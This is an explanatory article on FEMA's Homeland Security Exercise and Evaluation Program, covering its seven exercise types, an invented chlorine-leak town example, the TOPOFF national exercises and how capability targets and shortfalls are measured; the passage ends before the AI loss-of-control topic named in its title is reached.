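# The HSEEP exercise sequence, what it assumes already exists, and its use for AI loss of control

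## What are the seven HSEEP exercise types?

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is the United States doctrine for designing, running and evaluating emergency exercises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disaster preparedness and response within the Department of Homeland Security, publishes the doctrine. A FEMA bulletin, *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020), announced the current text, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), which replaced a 2013 version. The doctrine covers seven types of exercise. Participants talk or make decisions without deploying in four of them (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and respond in real time in the other three (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises).

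State, local and tribal governments are the main users, and some have little choice because certain FEMA grants require them to report their exercises. In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), FEMA estimated that 253 respondents would submit 471 HSEEP documents, which would take 14,458 working hours a year, or about 31 hours per document. More exercises than that presumably follow HSEEP, since organisations can use the method without reporting to FEMA. The Alabama Department of Public Health, for instance, runs its exercises on HSEEP principles, according to its *HSEEP* page. FEMA also intends the doctrine for businesses, hospitals, schools and charities, and invites all of them to adapt it.

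### Exercises, capabilities and after-action reports

FEMA defines an exercise as an event or activity, "delivered through discussion or action", that develops, assesses or validates plans, policies, procedures and capabilities. Both a meeting to write an evacuation plan and a rehearsal with fire engines and stretchers therefore count as exercises.

The 2020 doctrine defines a capability as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective by performing related tasks, under specified conditions, to target levels of performance. A fire engine, for example, is only part of a capability, which also needs a trained crew, a procedure and a standard to reach. The National Preparedness Goal, the federal statement of what a prepared country should be able to do, lists 32 "core capabilities", but organisations that do not use this list can substitute their own.

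Planners make a capability measurable by setting a capability target, which specifies a critical task, a size and a time limit. FEMA's example target for hazardous materials is to assess, contain and begin to clean up releases from a given number of sites within a given number of hours of an incident. Each jurisdiction sets its own numbers. If it performs below the target, the difference is a shortfall.

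An after-action report gives an overview of the exercise, analyses how the participants performed on each capability, and sorts the observations into strengths and areas for improvement. Evaluators write it by comparing what happened with what should have happened under current plans, then looking for the cause of any difference. FEMA pairs the report with an improvement plan, which lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. Both documents are expected outcomes of all seven exercise types, including the seminar.

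### Discussion-based and operations-based exercises

Four of the seven types are discussion-based exercises. A presenter or facilitator leads them, and they usually deal with strategy and policy. The other three are operations-based exercises, in which players react to a scenario as it unfolds, for example by opening communications or mobilising people and equipment. According to the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision Information Sheet* (2020), FEMA gave each group its own section in the latest revision to make the distinction clearer.

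Planners choose between discussion-based and operations-based exercises by purpose. A discussion may be enough to review a new policy or plan, but planners need an operations-based exercise to find out whether responders can carry it out. Evaluators at a discussion record what participants say they would do, while those at an operations-based exercise record what participants did, though under artificial conditions.

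| Type | Purpose | What players do | Real-time movement | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Explain authorities, plans, procedures and resources | Listen, with limited discussion | None | Report of issues raised, with action items |
| Workshop | Build a specific product | Draft and negotiate, often in small groups | None | Plan, procedure or mutual aid agreement |
| Tabletop exercise | Examine plans and roles against a scenario | Talk through problems that a facilitator poses | None | Recommended changes to plans |
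| Game | Explore decisions and their consequences | Make decisions under rules, often in teams | None; the pace may be slow or fast | Tested strategies, estimates of resources needed |
| Drill | Check one function in one organisation | Perform the task | Yes, on a small scale | Result against a set standard; training needs |
| Functional exercise | Test management, command and coordination | Run a command post or operations centre | Decisions and messages yes; crews and vehicles usually simulated | Analysis of how managers and staff performed |
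| Full-scale exercise | Test a response by several agencies together | Respond at the scene and at command level | Yes, people and equipment | Tested plans, resource requirements |

### One chlorine leak in seven exercises

What follows is an illustration. The town, its officials and all its results are invented, although some of the details have real parallels.

A valve on a parked rail tank car begins to leak chlorine on a weekday afternoon in a town of 45,000 people. Chlorine is a toxic gas that is heavier than air and spreads along the ground with the wind. The town has a fire department with a small hazardous-materials team, a police force, a hospital and an emergency operations centre, where officials coordinate a response. Its emergency plan has half a page on chemical releases. The hardest decision will be whom to evacuate and whom to tell to stay indoors with the windows shut. Officials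 in Toledo, Ohio, faced that decision in October 2026 after a chemical tank exploded. They ordered everyone within a mile to leave and told people within three miles to shelter in place, according to FireRescue1's *Ohio chemical tank explosion forces 900 to evacuate amid toxic gas fears* (2026).

The town starts with a seminar, the type closest to a lecture. The audience learns who has which powers, plans and resources through speakers, expert panels or case studies, with little time pressure or back-and-forth. FEMA recommends seminars to organisations that are developing plans or making major changes to them. Participants can also use a seminar to set objectives for future capabilities.

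In the seminar, the fire chief, a doctor and a hazardous-materials officer from the railway each speak for half an hour. The audience learns that the railway's own response contractor is three hours away by road, and that the fire chief and the police chief each expected to give the evacuation order. Nobody has tested anything yet, but the town knows who owns what and can settle the confusion about authority in an afternoon. Such confusion is common enough that FEMA's 2020 doctrine uses it as an example, in which the fictional Central City schedules a seminar to sort out roles among the organisations that respond to hazardous-materials incidents.

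Next the town holds a workshop, where participants must develop a product such as an emergency plan, a standard operating procedure or a mutual aid agreement (a promise between neighbouring jurisdictions to help each other). FEMA advises organisers to invite everyone with a stake and keep the subject narrow. Much of the work happens in breakout groups.

After two days the town has a six-page chlorine plan. The fire chief will order evacuations, the dispatch centre will send the public alert, and a neighbouring city will lend a second hazardous-materials team, which the drafters expect to arrive within 40 minutes. They also set a target, taken from another Central City sample, of alerting the public within 15 minutes of the first notification. The town can now measure itself against the plan, but it doesn't yet know whether its dispatchers can meet the 15-minute target.

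In a tabletop exercise, players sit together and talk through a scenario. The facilitator poses problems, and the group works on them without much hurry or blame for wrong answers. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from its training courses, distinguishes basic tabletops, in which the scenario stays fixed, from more advanced ones, in which scripted messages change it during play.

The town's facilitator opens the scenario at 2:10 p.m., with the wind from the west and the primary school due to let out at 2:45. Someone from the school district notices that the plan sends evacuees to a gymnasium directly downwind. Then a message arrives that the wind has turned, and the group realizes that the plan assigns nobody to watch the weather. The group finds both faults just by talking, but it also misses an error. A dispatcher says the alert would take "ten minutes, easily", and the group moves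 on because a tabletop offers no way to check.

A game adds rules, data and consequences. Often two or more teams play, sometimes against each other, and the results of their decisions may be scripted or calculated by a model during play. Players don't deploy actual resources. Games are similar to advanced tabletops, where players' decisions can also change the scenario, but in practice a game differs by having set procedures for determining the results of a decision. Identifying the critical decision points is a large part of evaluating a game.

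Two teams in the town play through the same gas leak several times. One prefers to evacuate and the other to keep people indoors, while a computer model estimates where the gas goes and how fast traffic moves. In these runs, evacuation works if the order goes out in the first ten minutes. After that, cars queue on a road that the cloud crosses, and staying indoors is safer. The town learns that this one decision matters most to the outcome and that the chance to evacuate safely passes early, at least in the model. With a faster leak or a different wind, the ten minutes might be five, so the planners would be wise to write down the assumptions next to the result.

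The drill is the first exercise type in which participants perform a task. It tests one function in a single organisation against an established standard, and participants get immediate feedback. Organisations also use drills to train on new equipment and maintain skills. FEMA notes that a clear procedure must be in place beforehand.

The dispatch centre drills the alert, which takes 22 minutes against a target of 15 because only one supervisor may approve the wording and that supervisor was out of the room. This is the town's first measurement of its performance, and it contradicts what the dispatcher told the tabletop group. The after-action report records the time and its cause. Under the improvement plan, the dispatch manager has a month to train a second approver. When the centre repeats the drill, the alert takes 13 minutes.

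The fire department, meanwhile, drills the physical task of closing the leak. *New safety train will help first responders respond to rail emergencies* (Abusaid, 2026) describes firefighters in Atlanta capping a simulated leak on 3 December 2026, aboard a training train donated by the railway Norfolk Southern. Police officers and other emergency staff can also practise on the train, according to WSB-TV's *After 3 metro Atlanta train crashes, first responders get new emergency training tool* (2026). A department that repeats such practice against a set time and procedure is running a drill in HSEEP's sense. In ordinary speech, "drill" covers much more. WLRH's *Emergency Agencies Conduct Large-Scale Train Derailment Drill Near Lee High School* (2026) uses the word for an event in Huntsville, Alabama, that was a full-scale exercise in HSEEP terms.

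A functional exercise puts managers under pressure while crews stay at their stations. NACCHO, the association of US county and city health officials, describes it as an exercise without "boots on the ground". Events arrive in real time, and staff in an operations centre or command post have to decide, communicate and keep records as they would in an emergency. Controllers work from a master scenario events list, a timeline of scripted events and the actions they expect from players. Other staff, in a separate room called the simulation cell, play the organisations that are not taking part.

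For four hours, the simulation cell telephones the town's operations centre, posing as the hospital, the railway, worried parents and a television reporter. No fire engines are actually sent out. The alert took 13 minutes in the second drill but takes 26 here, because the two people who send it are also answering the hospital's questions. A drill could not have revealed this, since it tests one task in isolation. The town now knows that two functions it can perform separately interfere with each other, and that it needs another person at that desk or a different division of work.

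The last type, the full-scale exercise, is typically the most complex of the seven and takes the most resources. Several agencies respond together, deploying real people and equipment, and participants usually work under the Incident Command System, the standard American structure for managing an emergency at the scene. Many activities run at once over a large site, and organisers must protect the players' safety, particularly around props and special effects. The realism has limits. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* shows a smoke machine simulating an ammonia leak, with a substitute tank because the correct model was unavailable.

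The town closes the siding on a Saturday and uses a smoke machine. Forty volunteers act as casualties, each carrying a card that lists symptoms. The neighbouring city's team takes 70 minutes to arrive, though the chlorine plan allows 40, and its radios cannot reach the town's channel. Outside the hospital, staff can decontaminate nine people an hour. Participants in the earlier exercises could only assume these figures, because nobody had driven the route or washed a patient. The exercise still differs from a real emergency because the smoke is harmless, the volunteers follow instructions, and the responders knew the date in advance.

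### Cost and planning time

Exercises later in the sequence take more effort. In FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises*, a diagram for trainees, seminars need the least commitment and full-scale exercises the most. The best public figures on planning time date from 2007, when *HSEEP Volume I*, the first part of that year's edition, included model timelines for discussion-based and operations-based exercises. For a discussion-based exercise, organisers set the budget and choose the planning team five months ahead, then hold the first planning conference three months ahead. For an operations-based exercise, they do the former at least seven months ahead and the latter at least six, and hold a second conference between the first and the exercise. Among discussion-based exercises, planners generally allowed more time for a tabletop than for a seminar or workshop.

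Much of the extra time goes into documents and logistics that a discussion-based exercise does not need. A tabletop can run on a situation manual, which gives the players the scenario and background. An operations-based exercise needs an exercise plan, the events list, a handbook for controllers and evaluators, a communications plan and a safe site. Outside help can lengthen the planning further. In 2007, a state that wanted to include the national medical stockpile in its exercise had to ask at least nine months in advance.

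The 2007 timelines put the final after-action report roughly 60 days after the exercise for both discussion-based and operations-based exercises. On that schedule, the invented town would spend about seven months on its tabletop, from first budget to final report, and at least nine on its full-scale exercise. Under the 2020 doctrine, the planning team sets the timing of the report.

Prices are harder to find, but the city of Santa Ana, California, has published contractors' estimates in its contract files. The estimates are undated, and the contractors present most of them only as examples. In one record, a seminar costs $5,000 to $25,000, a workshop $8,000 to $35,000 and a tabletop $25,000 to $50,000. In another, a drill costs $30,000 to $75,000 and a functional exercise $55,000 to $100,000. In a third, a full-scale exercise for 30 to 50 participants costs $150,000, and the factors affecting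 that cost include volunteers, media and moulage (make-up that imitates injuries).

These ranges overlap, so an elaborate tabletop can cost more than a simple drill, and moving from discussion-based to operations-based exercises need not add much cost. The largest increase comes at the end of the sequence, when several agencies have to act at the same time. The cost of a game presumably depends on how much modelling goes into it. Overtime for firefighters and police is not among the listed cost drivers, so the true cost of the larger exercises is probably higher.

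At these prices, one exercise of each type other than a game would cost the town between $273,000 and $435,000. A mid-sized town may well be reluctant to spend that much. FEMA does not ask it to run every type of exercise, or to run the ones it chooses in a fixed order.

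## Do the exercises have to be run in that order?

They don't, although older official guidance could easily give planners that impression. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2007) says an organisation should plan several years of training and exercises using a "building-block approach", in which activities focused on particular capabilities become steadily more complex. Discussion-based exercises normally came first, with seminars followed by workshops, the "second tier". Operations-based exercises were the "next level". A full-scale exercise would use plans that participants had developed in discussions and refined in smaller operations-based exercises.

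FEMA taught newcomers the same approach in an online course, *IS-120.A An Introduction to Exercises*. The course advised planners to build each exercise on the scale and experience of the previous one.

One reason for this order is cost. According to the course, a tabletop lets an organisation test its plans without paying to deploy anyone. If the invented chlorine town had started with a full-scale exercise instead of a tabletop, it might have discovered that the gymnasium was badly placed while forty volunteers and several fire crews stood by. At the prices in Santa Ana's files, the full-scale exercise would cost three to six times as much as the tabletop.

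Later exercises also depend on what participants produced in earlier ones. The town's dispatchers could drill against a target only because a workshop had set one. Earlier results help explain later ones, too. Without the drills, the town might have blamed slow dispatchers for the late alert in its functional exercise and sent them for more training.

Even in 2007, the order was only advice. The Department of Homeland Security allowed organisations to run any of the seven exercise types by itself. It told them to choose based on the capabilities they wanted to validate, the training and exercises they had already done, and their resources.

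The FEMA course gives an example of this kind of choice. Jim and Mary, from the emergency management office in fictional Jonesville, are planning the year's exercises. The town spent the previous year on drills and functional exercises for chemical incidents. It has since bought its equipment, trained its teams and dealt with many of the problems it found. Jim now wants a full-scale exercise at two new chemical plants, and Mary asks whether the town can handle an event with at least ten departments. Jim replies that the fire department, police and hospitals have each improved but haven't yet worked together. Both focus on whether Jonesville is ready, and neither proposes starting again with a seminar.

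### The progressive approach

By February 2012 FEMA's National Exercise Division had decided that the term "building block" was misleading because it implied "a linear progression of exercise types". In a fact sheet on a draft revision, also called *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, the division replaced it with "progressive approach", in which a series of exercises would share a set of objectives and aim to improve core capabilities. The change fitted the revision's wider aim of emphasising flexibility over compliance.

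The same draft would have stopped sorting exercises into two groups, discussion-based and operations-based. The division argued that guidance would be simpler if it referred to each type of exercise by name. Dropping the groups would also have removed the most obvious step in the old sequence, the one from talking to acting. But FEMA kept both groups, and they are still in the current doctrine. Its list of adopted changes, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) April 2013 Revision* (2013), includes the progressive approach but not the removal of the two groups.

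That doctrine, the 2020 *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, says, "Progressive exercise planning does not always imply a linear progression of exercise types." This leaves room for the traditional order, which many organisations will find sensible. FEMA still expects the exercises in a series to share priorities, become more complex and build on one another.

Exercises can become more complex without changing type. The chlorine town could hold one tabletop for its fire department, then a harder one that also includes the hospital and railway. The town could also return to an earlier type of exercise. After the neighbouring city's team arrived late, the obvious next step was a workshop to renegotiate the mutual aid agreement, followed by a drill to time the journey again.

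FEMA also expects organisations to deal with known shortfalls before exercising the affected capabilities. The town already knows that the visiting team's radios can't reach the town's channel, so running a second full-scale exercise to confirm this would be needlessly expensive. This advice applies to every type of exercise and may be more useful to a planner than a fixed order.

There is also a case for deliberately skipping the preparation. Responders who have just spent months discussing a scenario will probably handle it better than they would on an ordinary day, so an exercise without that preparation should show more accurately how they would respond to a real emergency. But many things may go wrong at once, which makes the causes hard to separate. The federal government has tried both approaches on a national scale.

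### TOPOFF 2000: a full-scale exercise with little notice

In 1998 the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that few top officials in federal agencies had ever fully taken part in preparedness exercises, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026). It called for an exercise that would include them. The result was TOPOFF, short for "Top Officials", a series of four full-scale exercises between 2000 and 2007 about terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

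The Department of Justice's *Justice Department, State Department to Conduct Exercises Combating Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) calls the first, TOPOFF 2000, a "single, no-notice" exercise. More than 6,000 people took part, including those in a parallel exercise around Washington, D.C. The National Response Team's *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 and National Capital Region (NCR) After-Action Report* (2001) describes a scenario in which terrorists released pneumonic plague in Denver on 17 May 2000. Nobody fell ill for several days, so active play began on 20 May. As patients filled Denver's hospitals that morning, a van exploded at the docks in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, and released mustard gas. Play ended on 24 May.

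"No-notice" was an exaggeration. A month earlier, the Los Angeles Times' *Nation to Test Its Response to Major Terrorist Attack* had named both cities and reported that the test would fall within a ten-day period in May. Denver-area officials had volunteered for it, according to Westword's *A Plague on All Your Houses*, and emergency workers there had already done a smaller bioterrorism exercise with a different weapon. Some of the Environmental Protection Agency and Coast Guard staff who helped plan the exercise, called "trusted agents", worked in the regional offices that would respond. Most players still didn't know exactly when the attacks would come or what form they would take, and they hadn't gone through the scenario in a series of seminars.

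Because the players had rehearsed so little, the exercise showed which procedures they actually used. The National Response Team, a group of 16 federal agencies that deals with oil and chemical spills, found that players had relied on local contacts and made too little use of the National Response Center, where a single call can alert all 16 agencies. Portsmouth also lacked a true unified command, in which agencies jointly direct a response, and this led to confusion and poor use of the available experts. Responders and health workers did not consistently take proper safety precautions. The notification system and the guidance on command already existed, so these were failures to follow procedure. A seminar on notification a month earlier might well have hidden the players' failure to use the Center enough.

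Other results are harder to interpret. Federal coordinators reached the Portsmouth site within an hour, but coordinators from that region had helped to prepare the exercise. The president's emergency declaration came sooner than the planners expected, so agencies had less chance to show what they could do beforehand. The National Response Team also accepted that the artificial conditions may have caused confusion that wouldn't occur in a real response.

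### TOPOFF 2: seminars first

For the second exercise, planners prepared the participants openly. The Department of Justice promised "a cycle of exercise activity of increasing complexity" and began it with a seminar on public communications on 17–18 July 2002. A seminar on bioterrorism followed in Chicago on 17–18 September. According to the official summary, *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003), the seminars also covered radiological attacks and the national direction of a response. In a separate seminar, senior officials from 25 federal, state and local agencies and the Canadian government discussed how they would work together.

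The full-scale exercise, held from 12 to 16 May 2003, simulated a "dirty bomb" (an explosive that scatters radioactive material) in Seattle and a release of pneumonic plague in Chicago. It involved more than 8,500 people and cost an estimated $16 million, according to Associated Press figures in CIDRAP News' *Multistate exercise tests response to biological, radiological attacks* (2003). Congress had appropriated $3.5 million for TOPOFF 2000, but that figure is not directly comparable with an estimate of total cost. A week before the start, the Department of Homeland Security's *TOPOFF 2* (2003) gave the public the starting time, the cities and the kind of attack each would face.

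The official summary calls this an "open" exercise with a building-block design, and reports that participants at every level found the approach enormously valuable. Top officials also took part for longer than in 2000, so the exercise reached questions that only they could settle. For example, when Illinois asked for a major disaster declaration, officials discovered that a biological attack did not clearly qualify as a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. When Seattle and King County raised their alert levels to red, other agencies were unsure what this required of them.

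The seminars missed some practical problems. The 64 Chicago-area hospitals that took part relied so heavily on telephones and fax machines that some mass faxes took two hours to send. Procedures that had seemed clear on paper, such as requesting medicines from the national stockpile, were much harder to carry out. The summary repeats a complaint from the 2000 report that there were too many command centres and response teams, and adds that TOPOFF 2 may have had even more.

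The openness also meant that many responders in Seattle "artificially" knew the bomb was radiological, so the exercise couldn't show how long they would have taken to find out, or how many would have walked into the contamination first. Exercises can be run in order without telling the players what is coming. Planners could have kept the seminars but, for instance, prepared people for several kinds of attack and kept the actual one secret.

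At least one senior participant disputed that TOPOFF 2 had followed a building-block sequence. Eric Holdeman directed emergency management for King County, which includes Seattle. In *Regional Cooperation & TOPOFF 2*, an online talk given six months later, Holdeman (2003) said that no series of increasingly complex exercises had led up to the full-scale one. At an early national seminar, several federal agencies had each declared itself in charge. Holdeman thought that the lack of intermediate exercises had hampered cooperation in the full-scale exercise.

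The two accounts can be reconciled. The preparatory events listed in the official summary were all seminars, so officials had plenty of chances to talk, but county staff may have had few to practise together. The seminar served its purpose by exposing the dispute over command. A functional exercise for the same agencies could then have tested a solution before thousands of people depended on it. Holdeman did praise a two-day cyber exercise held in the week before the main event, because the partners had planned it together and it examined real weaknesses.

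Holdeman also described an evaluation method that fits poorly with the building-block approach. Evaluators recorded who said and did what and later reconstructed the sequence of decisions, instead of measuring King County against its own plan. This method can show how a response unfolded, but it is a weak test of whether plans from earlier discussions work.

The two TOPOFF exercises can't show which approach is better, because they used different cities and, in part, different weapons, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 came between them. The Department of Homeland Security was also only about ten weeks old when TOPOFF 2 began. Still, the findings suggest that surprise is useful for checking whether people follow existing procedures, while preparation helps senior officials work through problems that are new to them. Federal planners stayed with preparation. The Department of Homeland Security's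 *After Action Quick Look Report* (2007) describes each TOPOFF exercise as a two-year cycle of seminars, planning events and exercises, ending in a full-scale exercise.

### National exercises and the doctrine in 2026

TOPOFF's successor, the National Level Exercise, follows a similar pattern. FEMA runs one every two years, with several parts leading to a large full-scale exercise. National Level Exercise 2026 began in April 2026 and will finish in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. In its scenario, a transnational terrorist organisation helps carry out cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, and participants must coordinate their response to the consequences. The participants include the state of Colorado, the FEMA regional office that covers it, other federal agencies and the trade association for investor-owned electricity companies.

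A long series can lose its most demanding part if a real emergency interrupts it. FEMA cancelled most of the 2020 exercise because it needed its staff for the COVID-19 response. Outsiders also have little chance to judge how well the current sequence works, because reports on the results of recent National Level Exercises are not public.

FEMA released the current edition of the HSEEP doctrine on 5 February 2020 and committed to reviewing it every six years, or as needed, so a review was due this year. As of early December 2026, FEMA does not appear to have published a new edition, though a review need not lead to one. In its June notice in the Federal Register, FEMA proposed extending the existing HSEEP reporting forms and did not mention a revised doctrine. For now, planners are still using the 2020 text.

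## What must already exist before each exercise can be run?

Planners may run the exercises in any order, but some types need more groundwork than others. A dispatch centre that has never written an alert procedure, for instance, cannot drill one. The 2020 HSEEP doctrine seems to assume that an organisation already has its plans and capabilities before it runs a drill, functional exercise or full-scale exercise, and that the exercise only checks them. It does not seem to assume this for seminars and workshops, and tabletops and games fall somewhere in between.

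### Exercises that start from a plan

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* requires organisations to have "clearly defined plans, procedures, and protocols" before they hold a drill. In a functional exercise, evaluators compare what players do with established plans, policies and procedures. Players in a full-scale exercise also carry out existing plans. FEMA does not list a new plan among the expected products of any of these three exercises.

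Before an exercise starts, planners also hold an initial planning meeting, where they choose which plans and procedures to evaluate and find out whether copies are available. They also refine the objectives there, which FEMA wants to be specific, measurable and achievable. An organisation that cannot do a task at all will struggle to write an achievable objective for it, so planners will tend to build operations-based exercises around tasks that people can at least attempt.

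FEMA's advice to deal with known shortfalls before exercising the capabilities they affect seems to support the same conclusion. If the chlorine town knows it has no decontamination unit, it should get one before it rehearses decontamination. But the advice applies only to shortfalls that someone has noticed, and a workshop is one way to deal with a shortfall.

The wider preparedness cycle is also ambiguous about whether the capability must come first. FEMA puts exercises fourth of five steps, after planning, organising and equipping, and training, which suggests that it must. But the cycle repeats, so an exercise one year can lead to the plan that responders test the next year.

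### Exercises that produce a plan

FEMA's definition of an exercise covers developing plans as well as testing them. An organisation that holds a workshop to write a plan usually doesn't have a good one yet. Seminar participants can set objectives for "future capabilities", so not every capability has to exist beforehand.

Seminars and workshops still have prerequisites. FEMA asks workshop organisers for clearly defined objectives, products or goals, so somebody must already have recognised that the town needs a chlorine plan. A seminar needs a speaker who knows the subject and an audience with some responsibility for it. Both are easy to find for a chlorine leak, because fire services and railways have long experience of such leaks.

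The prerequisites for a tabletop are less clear. Participants may be there to validate plans and procedures, and the usual product is a set of recommended changes to current plans, so a plan usually exists already. But FEMA also lets participants discuss concepts or work through a list of problems. The town could have held a tabletop when its emergency plan had only half a page on chemical releases. The evaluators would have had little to compare the discussion with, and their report would probably have consisted of questions for the people writing the full plan.

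Players in a game can try out existing strategies and ones that nobody has adopted yet, but the designers need rules and data to work out what each decision leads to. The town's computer model could estimate the results of evacuating people or keeping them indoors. If a player had proposed something else, such as parking a line of goods wagons across the path of the gas, the organisers would have had to extend the model or guess the result.

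The table's entries for drills and workshops are based on requirements that FEMA states explicitly. The other entries are inferred from the purpose and structure FEMA gives for each exercise type.

| Type | What must exist first | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar | A subject, someone who can explain it, and an audience with some responsibility for it | Plan, procedure, target and equipment |
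| Workshop | A defined product to work on, and people able to agree on it | The plan or agreement itself, and the means to carry it out |
| Tabletop exercise | A scenario and people who would have to respond to it; usually a plan, even a rough one | A finished plan, and evidence that anyone can carry it out |
| Game | Rules, a set of possible decisions, and some way to work out their results | A chosen strategy, and the resources to carry it out |
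| Drill | A written procedure, staff and equipment to attempt it, and a standard to measure against | The ability to meet the standard |
| Functional exercise | Plans for command and coordination, and staff to fill the posts | Crews and vehicles, which controllers usually simulate; evidence that the functions work together |
| Full-scale exercise | Plans and agreements that cover several agencies, with crews and equipment to deploy | The ability to meet the targets when everyone acts at once |

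The operations-based exercises therefore require a defined task and somebody to attempt it, but not a working capability. For example, the dispatch centre's first drill was useful because its staff missed the target. The procedure can also be new, since FEMA suggests using drills to evaluate new procedures and equipment.

An operations-based exercise can even reveal that a capability is missing, as the town's full-scale exercise did with the radio link. The responders discovered the gap because the plan had them working together and someone tried to use a radio. Nothing would have prompted them to look for a capability that the plan neither mentioned nor relied on.

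### Core capabilities and their targets

An organisation needs to say what it is trying to achieve before it can measure what is missing. FEMA's *Core Capability Development Sheets* (2019) do this for the 32 core capabilities, grouping them into five mission areas: prevention (of terrorism), protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Planning, public information and warning, and operational coordination belong to all five areas. Response has the most capabilities, with 15, from firefighting to the care of the dead. Each sheet describes a capability and lists training courses and likely partners, and most also give standard wording for setting a target. FEMA then points readers to HSEEP as a way to validate the result.

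Communities choose their targets through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA). They first identify the threats and hazards that concern them, then describe how these might unfold and estimate the impacts. In the third step they set targets by filling in the numbers in sentences written by FEMA. FEMA's *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* (2019) contains 39 of these sentences, because some capabilities need more than one. The infrastructure systems capability, for example, has separate targets for restoring water, wastewater, communications and power.

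The main sentence for mass care, which includes emergency shelter, has blanks for the number of people who need a bed, the number who need food and water, and the time by which they must have them. Other blanks cover people with disabilities or other particular needs, animals, and how long the service must last.

The community then compares its targets with its current abilities in a Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR). According to guidance from the Bay Area UASI, a regional security programme around San Francisco, the community must also identify the cause of each gap and describe the actions and investments needed to close it.

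An exercise evaluation guide is a form that lists the exercise's objectives, the capabilities involved, the targets and the critical tasks, which are the actions needed to reach each target. Planners write the guide for their own organisation, and evaluators fill it in as they watch the exercise. In the chlorine town's drill, the guide would have listed the public alert as the task, with a limit of 15 minutes, and the evaluator would have entered 22 minutes.

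In 2019 FEMA announced nine yes-or-no questions for the following year's assessments, including some about whether communities connect these parts. One is whether communities use their THIRA targets as criteria when they exercise a plan, and another is whether they record areas for improvement as gaps in the SPR. A community that answers no to both may have a good exercise programme and a careful assessment but make very little use of either in the other.

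The annual assessment is more rigid than the exercise doctrine, in which FEMA stopped limiting "capabilities" to the core list in 2020. The Central Texas Council of Governments, a regional body that covers seven counties, assesses the 32 core capabilities one by one in its *2025 Stakeholder Preparedness Review (SPR)* (2025). Its members can describe problems that a target leaves out, but only under one of the 32 headings.

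Almost any missing capability could be listed on the form under planning or operational coordination, but listing it there doesn't provide a way to measure it, because the standard target for planning is about how often a community updates its emergency plans.

### Calculating a shortfall

Suppose the county around the chlorine town sets a target of sheltering 5,000 people within 24 hours. The county is unlikely to ask 5,000 volunteers to spend a night in school gymnasiums, so evaluators count the shelter places that staff have opened and equipped by the deadline, and find 3,200.

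Shortfall = target − demonstrated performance = 5,000 − 3,200 = 1,800 people

Shortfall as a share of the target = 1,800 ÷ 5,000 = 36%

The county prepared about 133 places an hour. At that rate it would need 37.5 hours to reach 5,000, which is 13.5 hours more than the target allows. This assumes that staff could keep up the pace and that the county still had buildings to open after reaching 3,200 places.

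The percentage also doesn't show what causes the gap. Suppose the county has floor space for 6,000 people, camp beds for 4,500 and trained staff for 3,200. Staff numbers set the limit, so another 500 beds would not let the county shelter anyone else. Communities therefore have to break down each gap in the SPR into planning, organisation, equipment, training and exercises. A single total can also hide a larger shortfall for one group. If 500 of the 5,000 people need accessible shelter and the county has only 100 such places, the shortfall for that group is 80%.

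The Central Texas review has real examples of both forms. The region wants to warn 100,000 people within 20 minutes of learning about an incident, and estimates that it can now warn 30,000 within 15. The shortfall is therefore at most 70,000 people, since more warnings might go out in the remaining five minutes. The region can shelter its target of 1,250 people, but needs 12 hours instead of six.

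These figures are estimates, and some rest on little evidence. The Central Texas Council of Governments aims to keep a joint command structure running for ten days but estimates that it can manage seven. It explains that no emergency has yet required ten, so the shortfall may only reflect a lack of experience. It also reports that it can meet its target of recovering and identifying 50 dead within a week, although it has never exercised or used the plan. A functional or full-scale exercise could give a firmer figure for either capability.

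More basically, the calculation compares capability with a target, which may be lower than what a disaster would demand. Communities set targets for the capability they plan to build, and the Texas form defines a target as what the region "reasonably expects to achieve in the next 3-5 years". If a flood displaced 9,000 people, a county that had met its target of sheltering 5,000 would have a calculated shortfall of zero, even though 4,000 people would have no bed.

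### When there is nothing to subtract

The calculation works for shelter because people and hours are easy to count, the county has chosen a number, and everyone knows whose job it is. It does not work if any of these is missing.

Cybersecurity shows the difficulty with units. FEMA's standard target measures how often the appropriate authorities review cyber incident plans, and for how many critical facilities, rather than how many attacks are stopped or computers restored. FEMA acknowledges in its guidance that cyber capabilities are "often challenging to measure", and an assessor can at least verify that a plan was reviewed. But a water company could update its plan every year and still be unable to restart its pumps after an attack.

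Even this modest measure failed in Central Texas, which wants to review cyber incident plans every three years at three facilities but has no such plans. The form asks for an interval, so the assessors entered "every zero years", which would literally mean continuous review, far better than the target. They made the same entry for reviews of building codes because they did not know which codes were in force across the region. A zero on this form can therefore mean "none" or "unknown", and only the accompanying notes make clear which.

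The region is planning a cybersecurity exercise anyway, but has not said which type. Without a plan, it could usefully hold a workshop to write one, or a tabletop to find out what the plan should contain. In a functional exercise, evaluators would have no agreed procedure to compare the response against.

Setting a target can be just as hard, especially for an emergency that has never happened. Planners can use maps and records of past floods to estimate how many people a flood would displace. Without such evidence, any target they set is close to arbitrary. Expressing the shortfall as a percentage does not help, because an organisation that can currently do nothing has a shortfall of 100% whether it needs to treat 20 patients or 20,000.

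If no organisation is responsible for a task, evaluators do not know whose performance to measure, and the improvement plan written after the exercise has no owner to name. FEMA's guidance tells communities to count the capabilities within their geographic boundary, such as a state line. On a strict reading, the chlorine town could not count the railway's distant response contractor, even though that contractor might be the one to close the valve.

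### Shortfalls, missing capabilities and unimagined ones

FEMA uses the word "gap" loosely, but the gaps that an organisation may face differ in how much anyone knows about them.

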